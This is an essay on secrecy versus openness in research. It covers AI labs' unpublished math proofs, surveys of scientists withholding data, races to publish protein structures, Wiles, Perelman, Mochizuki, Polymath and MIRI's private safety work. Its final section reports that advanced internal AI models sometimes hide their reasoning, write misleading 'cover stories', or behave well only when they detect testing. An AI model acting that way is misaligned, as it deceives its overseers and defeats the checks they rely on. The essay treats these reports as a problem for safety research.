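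A correct proof may also be impossible to read. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead an outside group to understand and check its refutation, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. According to 许, they signed no confidentiality agreement and received no pay. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team produced a clearer one before the release. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". Badly written proofs are not unique to AI or secret work, as Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), but outsiders can't improve a proof until they have seen it.

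### Better models or more secrecy?

The companies' success is weak evidence about the effect of secrecy, because they also had private models and enormous computing power. For an earlier result on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory, Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude. An employee who was not a mathematician asked it to attempt a famous problem. It tried 650 ideas, and all failed. When he told it to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a weaker but new result.

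A mathematician who had 650 ideas fail might lose years and some of her reputation. A laboratory that loses little when an idea fails can explore freely even if it works in the open, though people often credit that freedom to secrecy.

The published successes are also only a selection of what the companies' AI attempted. In early October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major problems, but according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), its AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. Thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI saying much the same about an earlier batch of ten. Another commenter replied that a record of what went wrong might be worth more to mathematics than the successes. If the companies don't publish their failures, others may spend time and computing power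 on approaches that have already failed.

Academics with a good enough model can make such discoveries too. On the same day as the two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network, solving a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson reports that they credited OpenAI's 6.2 Astra with the main ideas, and that they checked and simplified the proof themselves.

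## Surveys of scientists on withholding and early sharing

University scientists nearly always plan to publish their work, but many say little about it until they do. Surveys show how often they hold things back, the reasons they give, and how they think other people's secrecy harms them.

### Refusals and delays

Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital ran the best-known surveys of secrecy in academic science. *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) reports that in one of them, published by David Blumenthal and colleagues in 1997, almost 20% of life scientists said they had delayed a publication by more than six months. Most wanted time to apply for a patent or to protect their lead over other scientists. But Krimsky (2018) notes that 28% of the 410 scientists who had held back results did so to delay the publication of undesired ones.

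For a later survey, the hospital's team approached 2,893 life scientists, according to Bioethics Today's *Research Secrecy Revealed*. The scientists worked at the 100 American universities that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health. About 64% replied, including 1,240 geneticists. Of the geneticists who had asked other academics for data, materials or information about published work, 47% had been refused at least once in three years, according to Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002).

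Scientists refused only about 10% of all requests, so refusals were less common than the 47% figure makes them sound. If each request independently has a 10% chance of refusal, someone who makes six requests has a 47% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.9^6).

Reported rates of secrecy also depend on what a survey counts. About 12% of the hospital's respondents admitted refusing a request, while 44% of the geneticists had withheld information in some form. *Sharing in Science* (American Scientist, 2002) gives a figure closer to early-stage research, reporting that about 30% of academic geneticists had withheld results from other academics before publication at least once in three years.

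Of the respondents, 28% said withholding had stopped them from confirming published research, and 21% said it had led them to abandon a promising line of research. According to MIT Technology Review, 73% of the geneticists thought withholding was slowing progress in their field. That is an opinion about other people's work, so the 21% figure is better evidence, although only the respondents judged whether the research they abandoned was promising.

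Junior scientists had similar experiences. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* reports a 2003 survey by Vogeli and colleagues of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in the life sciences. About 23% had been refused a request related to published research, and 21% had been refused one related to unpublished research. Only 8% admitted refusing a request about their own published work.

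These answers are more than 20 years old, and scientists now share data differently. Eric Campbell, who led the hospital's genetics survey, repeated it in 2013. He told Medical Xpress (2015) that scientists used to control access to their data, but public repositories were increasingly taking over that role. Harvard Medical School reports that the National Institutes of Health also contributed to this change by requiring grant applicants to explain how they would share data. These changes probably affected finished work most, because scientists usually deposit data when they are ready to publish.

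### Who talks before publication

Jerry Thursby, Carolin Haeussler, Marie Thursby and Lin Jiang asked more than 7,100 academics in nine fields whether they disclosed results before publication. More than 67% did, according to Georgia Tech's 2018 summary of the survey, *Letting the Cat Out of the Bag*. Their most common reason was to get feedback. Others wanted to claim credit, find collaborators or deter rivals from working on the same problem.

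Mathematicians were the most likely to share results before publication, at 78%, followed by biologists, social scientists and agricultural scientists, at around 75%. The figure was 56% for engineers and 43% for computer scientists. Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication* reports that the people who shared least were the most worried about rivals publishing first. Marie Thursby suggested that some scientists worry less because their work needs equipment that few rivals have.

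The timing of disclosure matters most for early-stage discovery. Even in fairly open fields, scientists mostly share results they already trust. About 40% of researchers typically disclosed a result once they were sure of it but before submitting a paper, and fewer than 7% disclosed at the earliest, conceptual stage.

Hong and Walsh studied work in progress more directly by comparing a 1966 survey of academic scientists with a smaller one from 1998. Both surveys asked how safe people felt discussing their current research with others doing similar work.

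| | 1966 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental biologists who did not feel safe talking to everyone | 55% | 87% |
| The same, for biologists, physicists and mathematicians together | 49% | 72% |
| Experimental biologists at least slightly worried that a rival would publish first | 63% | 81% |

In the 1998 survey responses, worry about rivals predicted secrecy better than anything else Hong and Walsh measured. Scientists with industry funding were more secretive, but those who collaborated with people in industry were, if anything, less secretive.

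Biologists appeared much more guarded in the 1998 survey than in the 2018 survey by Thursby and colleagues. Their habits may have changed, but the survey questions also differed. A biologist who showed a finished result to two friends before publishing it but avoided her closest rivals would count as open in the 2018 survey and secretive in the 1998 one.

Recent figures suggest that scientists still withhold many results. The publisher Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers for *The state of null results*, which covers experiments that don't find the expected effect. Of those who had produced such results, 68% had shared them in some form, but only 30% had submitted any to a journal. According to *The benefits of sharing null results*, 68% of all respondents remembered using someone else's null results, for example to change their own methods. People who care about null results were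 probably more likely to answer, so the true rate of sharing may be lower.

### Why scientists are secretive early and open late

Scientists get credit for being the first to publish, which is why Merton thought they would share their findings. But the same reward encourages them to keep quiet beforehand. Suppose a biologist has an idea that will take her a year to test, and a larger laboratory could test it in six months. If she describes it at a conference, that laboratory may publish first, and she would have no way to prove the idea was hers. Once she has the result, waiting to publish becomes the greater risk, because a rival may publish before her.

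Scientists have long looked for ways to claim an idea without revealing it. Hong and Walsh recall that Robert Hooke announced his law of tension in the seventeenth century as an anagram. Nobody could use the law until he explained it, but he could later prove that he had known it. In the late 1980s, the physicist Paul Chu submitted two papers on superconductors in which a key formula had Yb, the symbol for ytterbium, instead of Y, for yttrium. The wrong formula leaked, and some people who followed it accused him of misleading them deliberately. Chu said it was a mistake, and he corrected the formula before publication.

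Among the geneticists in American Scientist's survey, about 91% agreed at least somewhat that scientists should share results freely with all their peers, but 51% also agreed that scientists should keep their newest findings secret to protect their priority. Of those who had withheld results, 75% rated protecting their students' ability to publish as very important and 67% rated protecting their own that way, but only 21% gave that rating to agreements with industrial sponsors.

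Protecting priority may not be the only reason scientists keep early work to themselves. They also avoid announcing results that might be wrong, and someone with only a vague idea may not think it worth mentioning.

### The cost of coming second

A scientist is "scooped" when a rival publishes the same discovery first. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures the harm using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Scientists deposit a structure shortly after submitting a paper, but the archive keeps it hidden until about the time of publication, usually two to six months later. If two teams deposit the same structure while both deposits are hidden, neither can have copied the other's.

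Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners, mainly because they appeared in less prestigious journals. The losing paper still received 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Hill and Stein then asked 822 structural biologists what they would expect if they had just finished a very promising project.

| | Biologists' average guess | All projects in the archive | Projects most like the one in the question |
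|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after losing the race | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 13.5% |

A scientist who believes the guesses expects to lose about 16% of her citations to the risk of a scoop (27% of 59%). The closest matches in the archive imply about 1%. Scientists may be keeping secrets because of a danger they greatly overestimate. But the biologists may have been thinking of a wider range of rival papers than Hill and Stein counted. The risk may also be low partly because biologists are so secretive. In the same survey, 80% said they rarely or never circulated findings before journal publication. The archive shows how often rivals win when they learn nothing about a project until the end, and they might win more often if they heard about it a year earlier.

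Some teams learned that they had lost after collecting their data but before depositing a structure, when they could still change their plans. These teams spent about 1.4 years longer on their projects than teams that had already deposited. They included more structures in their papers, wrote more about what the protein does, and more often used an existing structure as a template for working out their own. Hill and Stein could follow only the teams that carried on, but the rival's disclosure seems to have led these teams to do new work, much as earlier publication of patent applications led inventors to move away from their direct rivals.

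Little-known laboratories have particular reason to worry. When a team with a strong reputation beat a weaker one, it received 65% of the pair's citations, but the weaker team received only 46% when it won.

### Rushed protein structures

Fear of losing a race also affects how carefully people work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used what scientists knew before starting on a protein structure, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it, to predict how many citations the structure would attract. Scientists finished structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations over two months sooner than those at the 10th, but the quality of the more promising structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality scores measure how precise the experimental data are and how well the proposed structure fits them.

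Structures of promising proteins might be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, whose task was to fill gaps in the archive and who published papers on only about 20% of their structures. In these groups, quality fell less steeply as promise rose. The difference suggests that competition alone lowered the quality of the most promising structures by about 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work by more than four months.

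They also ran an experiment in which they asked some structural biologists to imagine that another team was almost certainly working on the same project, and others that probably nobody was. Those who imagined a rival said they would finish in 11 months on average, compared with 17 for the rest, and planned slightly fewer checks. Researchers in other fields gave broadly similar answers, although fewer than one in ten invitees completed the survey.

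Other scientists eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

Secrecy probably adds to the rush, because scientists have to guess whether they have rivals. A team that knew it was alone could take the full 17 months. But openness would not remove the pressure on teams that did have rivals. The structural genomics groups were more careful because they had less to gain from being first, and a funder can reduce that incentive without making anyone's research secret.

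Hill and Stein expect the effect to be weaker where researchers disagree about which projects are promising or are trying to open a new line of inquiry. Both conditions are common in early-stage discovery. Researchers are less likely to race to pursue an idea that most of their field thinks is wrong, so whoever has it may have less need to hide it from rivals.

### Telling some people some of it

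In a survey described in American Scientist, 52% of geneticists who had shared results before publication said that sharing had led to collaborations and new publications, and 41% said it had enabled research that would otherwise have been impossible. But 35% said a rival had scooped them. According to the article, the benefits probably came mainly from sharing within a small group of trusted colleagues.

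The management researcher Andrew Nelson (2016), in *How to Share "A Really Good Secret"*, examined how scientists choose what to tell and to whom. He conducted 46 interviews and read 58 oral histories about four techniques. Two came from biotechnology: recombinant DNA, which inserts foreign DNA into an organism, and PCR, which makes many copies of a piece of DNA. The other two were digital audio techniques, one for imitating musical instruments and one for compressing sound, which underlies the MP3 format. Scientists used four tactics:

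- **Trust.** They taught the technique to people they knew. Herb Heyneker of the biotechnology company Genentech spent almost two weeks in a Zurich laboratory showing its staff how to work with recombinant DNA.
- **Partial withholding.** At a conference with a competitor in the audience, Heyneker described a molecule's general structure but left out its DNA sequence.
- **Delay.** Stanley Cohen, who invented recombinant DNA with Herb Boyer, didn't want to discuss it until it was in print.
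- **Patents.** Cetus, the company where PCR was invented, wanted both a patent and a publication in place before it sold a product.

Boyer disagreed with Cohen about waiting because he wanted feedback from the scientists at an important meeting. Scientists can sometimes get criticism from a few people they trust without alerting everyone else. This works in conversation and hands-on teaching, but not in a published paper, which anyone can read. One audio engineer compared full publication to standing on a chair and announcing a secret to the whole cafeteria.

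University and company scientists faced much the same dilemmas. A music professor worried that a seminar talk might keep his group from getting a patent, and a research director at Cetus worried about who would publish first.

The friends a scientist turns to for criticism may have trained in the same laboratories and share the same assumptions, and a newcomer may have no such friends. Nelson chose four techniques that transformed their fields, so his interviews don't show how often these tactics fail. The interviews also mostly concern sharing a method that already worked, which is easier to divide into parts than a vague idea.

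### What respondents cannot know

Surveys of scientists record many discoveries that secrecy hindered and almost none that it protected, because the benefits of secrecy are much harder to notice than the harms. When a colleague refuses to send a geneticist a sample, she remembers it and can name the experiment she gave up. But if she develops an unfashionable idea in private for two years and it succeeds, she can't tell whether colleagues would have talked her out of it, improved it or ignored it.

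The questions add to this imbalance. American Scientist's report lists priority, effort, distrust and promises to sponsors among the reasons for withholding, but not fear of ridicule or a wish to avoid copying the field. These motives may be missing because the questionnaire, which was mostly fixed-choice, did not include them.

Respondents also overlook some of the harm from secrecy. A scientist whose unpublished work contains a mistake doesn't know which outsider would have spotted it. A team that spends six months on a hopeless experiment may not find out that another laboratory had already tried it and left the results unpublished.

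## Solitary researchers, closed meetings and online mass collaboration

Surveys miss most of the ideas that privacy protected, so defenders of secrecy tend to cite famous individuals. Their favourite example is Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem after about seven years of work that he hid from nearly all his colleagues.

### Seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In 1986 Ken Ribet showed that this would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a kind of equation studied in number theory. Any counterexample to Fermat's claim would produce a curve that the conjecture rules out. Few mathematicians thought anyone could prove the conjecture. John Coates, who had supervised Andrew Wiles's doctorate, later said he had not expected to see it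 proved in his lifetime.

Wiles, then a professor at Princeton, began work that summer. According to a biography from the Abel Prize (2016), he worried that news of it would attract too much attention and break his focus, so he confided only in his wife. Simon Singh writes in his history of the theorem that Wiles also published a stock of finished work bit by bit, so that nobody would wonder what he was doing.

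Wiles wrote in an account for the Shaw Prize that after five years he had reduced the problem to a type of question he had studied early in his career, and that he spent two more years on that question. Early in 1993 he told a colleague, Nick Katz, about the work and gave a graduate course so that Katz could check a crucial part of the argument. The students didn't know what the course was for and drifted away. Katz found no mistake, and Wiles announced the proof in Cambridge on 23 June, as the magazine Plus recounts.

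Katz then helped referee the written version, emailing questions that Wiles answered one by one until late August, when an answer failed to satisfy the reviewers. Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* describes how Wiles first thought the problem was small and then saw parts of the proof fail. The gap was in the part that Katz had already heard in the course.

Wiles tried to repair the proof alone, then brought in Richard Taylor, a former student. He kept the manuscript private, although other mathematicians wanted to see it. In September 1994 he realised that an approach he had dropped years earlier would replace the faulty section. The proof appeared in 1995 as two papers, one of them written with Taylor.

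Privacy let Wiles work for a long time without interruption on a problem that experts thought was out of reach. His permanent job also helped, since a younger mathematician could not have gone so long without a major result. But he kept up with other mathematicians' work. He started from Ribet's published theorem, and the method in the faulty section extended recent work by Matthias Flach, which Coates had mentioned to him at a conference in 1991.

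Outside checking revealed an error that Wiles and a friendly listener had missed, but two people worked out the repair in private.

Secrecy may also have delayed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If Wiles had published his reduction of the problem in 1991, Taylor and others could have started on the remaining step more than two years sooner. They might have finished earlier, which would have been good for number theory but bad for Wiles if they had done it without him.

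### Perelman and Mochizuki

Grigori Perelman worked largely alone in St Petersburg for about seven years on the Poincaré conjecture. It states that a finite three-dimensional space without edges must have the shape of a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Between November 2002 and July 2003 he put three papers on a public server, and he explained them in lectures in the United States. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott posted notes online as they worked through his argument. They found some errors and missing steps, but Perelman's own methods could fix all of them. By 2006 three teams had written out the proof in full.

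Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University had a very different reception. In August 2012, after more than a decade of solitary work, he posted more than 500 pages and announced a proof of the abc conjecture, according to Scientific American's *Math Mystery*. The conjecture concerns sums a + b = c of whole numbers with no common factor. For example, in 5 + 27 = 32, the primes that divide the three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and their product, 30, is smaller than 32. The conjecture is that c seldom exceeds this product by much. More exactly, for any power greater than 1, c exceeds the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

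| | Wiles | Perelman | Mochizuki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tools | Mostly familiar to specialists | A method Richard Hamilton had published | A new theory of his own |
| First public announcement | June 1993 | November 2002 | August 2012 |
| General acceptance | 1995, after a repair | About 2006 | None |

Mochizuki had published earlier papers in his field, so he was more isolated than secretive. He developed his new branch of mathematics in "virtual isolation" (Scientific American, *Bizarre Proof to Torment Mathematicians for Years to Come*), and hardly anyone else could read it when he finished. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jacob Stix circulated a rebuttal focused on one crucial passage (Scientific American, *Mathematical Proof That Rocked Number Theory Will Be Published*). A journal based at Mochizuki's own institute nevertheless published the proof in 2021.

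The dispute has continued since then. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) calls the proof incomplete and offers his own version of the theory. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, Mochizuki (2025) attributes the objections to mathematical misunderstandings.

An international group called LANA has been trying to settle the matter with the proof checker Lean. The group worked for more than two years before telling the public about the project, according to ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification of IUT* (2026). In March 2026 its leader said that the members could not yet tell whether the unresolved points were real gaps or failures of their own understanding. Peter Woit of Columbia University reports in *Various and Sundry* that by July they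 had located a precise gap, which they called a "wall". Mochizuki is also working with Lean, but he treats it as a tool for communication (*On the Formalization of IUT*, 2026).

On 8 December 2026, Spider's Web's *Matematyk z Anthropic ogłosił, że rozwiązał kilka największych zagadek. Z pomocą Claude'a* reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used Claude to solve several of the largest problems in number theory, including the abc conjecture. Proving the conjecture by a different route would not repair Mochizuki's argument.

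Mochizuki's case counts against isolation whether or not his argument is right, though it is only one case. If the argument is right, isolation has helped to keep it from being accepted for 14 years. Otherwise, an early critic might have saved him much of a decade.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematicians can now check some private work without learning the theory behind it. In November 2026 Alpöge posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on his website. People can't read it, but it is in a formal language that a computer can check (TechSpot, *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI*, 2026). The following month, Bhatt and Kollár released 4.5 million lines of Lean code in *Resolutions* (2026) from somebody who wanted to stay anonymous. The code proves that mathematicians can smooth out the sharp points of certain geometric shapes in settings where this had been an open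 problem for decades. The two professors' computer took several days to check it. In the past, an unknown author who gave no explanation would have had little chance of being taken seriously.

A solitary mathematician could use the same tools to catch a gap like the one found in Wiles's proof in 1993 before telling anyone. According to Anthropic, a team of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in August 2026, and the humans involved contributed no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. But the agents worked from a finished proof, following a 1995 account of Wiles and Taylor's argument, as Kevin Buzzard notes in Xena's *FLT* (2026).

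Outside readers are still useful. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that people need to run certain tests before they trust Lean code written by AI, and that nobody had run them systematically for the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October. About 45% of those manuscripts came with some Lean code. The release also let outsiders examine the rest, three of which have since been retracted because of a sign error.

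### Discoveries left in a drawer

Henry Cavendish, Merton's example of a secretive scientist, kept to himself two electrical laws that others later rediscovered. In the early 1770s he established by experiment that the force between electric charges falls with the square of the distance. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law in 1785. In 1781 Cavendish found that the current through a conductor is proportional to the voltage. He had no instrument to measure current, so he compared the shocks he felt. Georg Ohm published that law in 1827. By the time James Clerk Maxwell edited Cavendish's electrical papers in 1879, they were of interest mainly to historians.

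By the 1820s, Carl Friedrich Gauss had privately worked out much of a geometry in which more than one parallel to a line can pass through the same point. His reason for not publishing it fits the case for secrecy almost exactly. In 1829 he told a friend that he feared an outcry from the "Boeotians", an ancient byword for dull people. Nikolai Lobachevsky began publishing the same geometry that year, and a Russian reviewer later mocked him for it, so Gauss's fear had some basis.

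But Gauss's silence harmed others. When János Bolyai published his own version in 1832, Gauss replied that he could not praise it, because that would mean praising himself. Bolyai was crushed and published almost nothing more. Other mathematicians largely ignored the subject for some 30 years, until Gauss's letters were published after his death and showed that he had taken it seriously. Privacy may have helped Gauss to think freely, but it delayed follow-on work by others.

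### The hermits nobody remembers

Lists of great solitary scientists suffer from survivorship bias because they leave out people who worked alone and failed. Christos Papakyriakopoulos lived in near seclusion in Princeton and spent much of his last two decades on the Poincaré conjecture, but died in 1976 without a proof. Specialists remember him for earlier work but don't cite him as evidence about working alone.

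Finding out whether solitude helps requires knowing how many people tried each way of working, as well as how many succeeded. Suppose 1,000 people work on hard problems alone and five succeed, while 5,000 work openly and 50 succeed. Those who worked openly were twice as likely to succeed, even though the five solitary successes make memorable stories. Nobody has such figures for real mathematicians, partly because private work, like classified research, can stay hidden whether it fails or succeeds.

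The famous cases also come disproportionately from mathematics, where one person can work without a laboratory and a reader can check the whole argument on paper. A biologist who worked in secret for seven years would still need equipment, samples and someone to repeat the experiments.

### Small teams and disruptive papers

Citation data avoid some of this bias, because they include ordinary papers as well as famous ones. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They scored each one for disruption, which means how far later work cites it without also citing the work it built on. The score is

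(A − B) / (A + B + C)

where A is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only its references. If A is 8, B is 2 and C is 10, the score is 6/20, or 0.3. A score near 1 means that the paper has displaced its predecessors, and a score near −1 means that people treat it as an addition to them.

Papers became steadily less disruptive as teams grew. Lone authors were about as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive ones. Small teams also drew on older and less popular ideas, while large teams tended to build on recent successes.

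Later critics have questioned the score. Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a paper with no recorded references scores 1 once anybody cites it, because B and C must both be zero. Databases often lack references for papers that do have them, which could inflate lone authors' scores if their records are less complete. Alexander Petersen and colleagues argued that longer reference lists lower the score, since later work has more chances to cite one of the references. After adjusting for this, they found a different relationship between team size and the score. The original result may still be partly right, but the score is an unreliable measure of originality.

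Even a perfect score wouldn't measure secrecy, because the number of authors shows how many people did the work, not how many others heard about it. A team of three can work openly by posting its notes every evening, while the Manhattan Project was secret despite its enormous size. Lone authors often present unfinished work at seminars and thank a dozen colleagues for criticism.

### Meetings that stay off the record

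The Gordon Research Conferences, which the chemist Neil Gordon started in 1931, combine secrecy towards outsiders with openness among participants. Researchers in one field spend about five days together, usually somewhere secluded, with free afternoons for conversation. They may not record talks, photograph slides or cite what they hear without the speaker's permission, and the conferences publish no proceedings. The organisers want people to present results that aren't ready for print.

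This could suit early-stage discovery well. A speaker can test a weak idea on competent critics without seeing it quoted later, and listeners hear about it long before publication. Participants meet for a week and then go home to work apart, rather like the groups with intermittent contact in the route-finding experiment. But even with the rule, rivals remember what they hear, so speakers still depend on trust.

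Sen Chai and Richard Freeman (2019), in *Temporary colocation and collaborative discovery*, studied who worked together after these conferences. Attendees became more likely to write papers with other attendees. Some may have gone because they were already looking for collaborators, which is hard to fully control for in this kind of comparison.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of confidentiality, because everyone who attended a Gordon conference got the rule along with the meals, the long afternoons and the company of specialists. Meeting in person probably explains a good deal of the result. In 2012 Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting, an ordinary open conference, at short notice. Raquel Campos, Fernanda Leon and Ben McQuillin found that people who had been due to attend became about 16% less likely to write papers with one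 another. To measure what the Gordon rule adds, someone would have to impose it on some meetings and not on otherwise similar ones. New papers co-written by attendees would also be a poor test of whether people had shared bolder ideas.

### The Polymath Project

At the opposite extreme, the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked in January 2009 whether a large group could solve a problem in the comments on his blog. Anybody could join. He asked people to post small thoughts, even ones that might be wrong, and not to work on them privately for long. Others kept a wiki so that newcomers could catch up.

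The first problem concerned a version of noughts and crosses on boards with many dimensions. Somebody filling a fixed share of the cells, perhaps 1%, can easily avoid completing a line of three on a small board, but this becomes impossible once the board has enough dimensions. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved this in 1991 with advanced methods, and Gowers wanted an elementary proof.

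After 37 days Gowers announced that the group had probably found one. By then 27 people had written about 800 substantial comments, according to an article by Gowers and Michael Nielsen in *Nature*. The successful argument was not the one Gowers had suggested at the start, so the open group did not simply follow its famous leader. But the participants already knew that the theorem was true, and looking for a better proof is easier than searching without knowing whether there is anything to find.

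Several later projects stalled. One, in 2010, took on a problem of Paul Erdős about infinite lists made up of +1 and −1. It concerns the totals from adding numbers at regular steps through a list, such as the third, sixth, ninth and so on. Erdős asked whether, in every such list, some choice of step length and stopping point makes the total as far from zero as one likes. The group simplified the problem and ran computer searches, but then had no more ideas. In 2015 Terence Tao, who had taken part, proved that the answer is yes. A reader's comment on his blog had prompted him to combine one of the group's simplifications with a new theorem by two other mathematicians. The project failed to solve the problem, but its public record was useful five years later.

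Stalled projects seem to have lacked pieces that many people could work on at once. They also depended on a few leaders with time to spare, and latecomers had to read a great many comments before contributing. The problem of gaps between prime numbers was much easier to divide among many people. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer who had worked alone for years, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other, and anyone could then try to lower that number.

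| Date | Who | Largest gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Zhang, alone | 70,000,000 |
| Summer 2013 | Polymath | 4,680 |
| November 2013 | James Maynard, alone | 600 |
| Spring 2014 | Polymath, with Maynard | 246 |

Both new starts came from individuals, though Tao found an approach like Maynard's at about the same time. The open group was very good at exploiting them, with dozens of people improving separate parts of an argument within weeks. This fits the programming contests, where open code produced many small improvements, but one sequence of results can't establish that individuals should explore and crowds should exploit.

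Credit is another obstacle. The early papers appeared under a collective pseudonym, D.H.J. Polymath, which does little to help someone get a job. Polymath's best-known leaders already had secure positions and Fields Medals. Scientific American's *The Open Science Paradox* argues that young scientists will always have reasons for secrecy, because they must make a name for themselves before they get a permanent post. Its author supports open science but admits to having been secretive as a postdoc.

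More recent collaborations work in public, even on minor edits to their papers. The Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) shows Tao and his co-authors waiting for one another's edits, adding a forgotten acknowledgement and replacing a figure that had misleading spikes.

### A proposal to make all research visible

*Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (Samsonau, 2026) proposes that scientists work more like open-source programmers. They would record each change of direction, correction and dead end, and anyone who disagreed with a decision could copy the project up to that point and take it in a different direction. For example, two climate groups that disagreed about clouds could share everything up to that assumption and then compare the consequences. This should reduce duplication and make alternatives easier to pursue, since a dissenter wouldn't need to start again.

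Scientists may avoid risky ideas if everyone can see them fail. Samsonau replies that people once feared the same about open-source code, but visibility made errors seem normal and encouraged bolder experiments. He adds that a record of five ambitious failures before a success is more impressive than a paper that presents the sixth attempt as the only one.

He gives no data for this, and the comparison with software is only partly convincing. A programmer can often fix a bug in an afternoon, while a failed experiment may use up a three-year grant. His example also ends in success, whereas a young scientist with five visible failures and no sixth attempt may look worse to a hiring committee than one whose failures nobody saw. Polymath's stalled projects did its leaders no obvious harm, but those leaders were hardly typical.

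Samsonau concedes more than his title suggests by accepting that people may develop an idea privately, provided that they release the full history along with their conclusions. Under that rule, Wiles could have kept his seven years of privacy and published his notebooks in 1995. This would still have been final disclosure, but with a much better record, showing other mathematicians which approaches had failed and why. It would not have helped anyone who needed his partial results in 1991. The rule also would not bring to light the work of someone like Papakyriakopoulos, who never reached a conclusion to release.

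## AI safety research done in private

AI safety researchers who work in private can't check their results the way a mathematician can now check a proof by computer before showing it to anyone. Safety researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend (alignment), how to notice when a system is pursuing something else, and how to limit the damage if it is.

Progress in AI safety is hard to measure because a model can pass every available test and still be unsafe. Tests cover only the situations their designers thought of, and a capable model may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. One safeguard is to have models write out their reasoning so that people can check it for signs of trouble. But the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes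 hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story". Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, told Fortune (2026) that the field still had no reliable way to align AI, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

A safety method that doesn't work can look like one that does, much as Theranos's faulty blood tests produced plausible numbers. This makes outside critics especially useful and a private team's progress hard to judge.

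### Private by default at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, has explained in unusual detail why it decided to work in private. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most new results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside the institute unless staff decided to release them, usually for a particular expected benefit to safety.

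Most AI developers train models by gradient descent, gradually adjusting a huge set of numbers to make the model perform better. The result often works well, but nobody designed its inner workings, so people struggle to understand them. MIRI wanted a different foundation for AI that would be transparent from the start. Soares called the immediate goal "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student can now handle. The research was at an early stage, since nobody knew which approach would work.

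MIRI worried that its ideas might help other people build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Soares contrasted two kinds of insight, using interval arithmetic and probability theory as examples. In interval arithmetic, a computer keeps an upper and lower bound for each number. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing a similar idea about AI would be harmless. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of insight its own work would produce.

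Researchers also reported that the worry made them shy away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet worked out. MIRI then tried closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a slow approval process. Researchers said they thought more freely there and brainstormed about a wider range of ideas. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues right away and wait to assess its dangers until they wanted to tell outsiders. Los Alamos had also combined secrecy towards the outside world with free discussion within the laboratory.

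Soares's account is some of the most direct testimony that privacy can help researchers explore a wider range of ideas at an early stage. The surveys of geneticists contain nothing comparable. But MIRI's researchers held back mainly because they feared doing harm, a concern that would not affect most sciences. Soares also does not count the ideas from open and closed sessions, and people who expected privacy to help may have been inclined to notice that it did.

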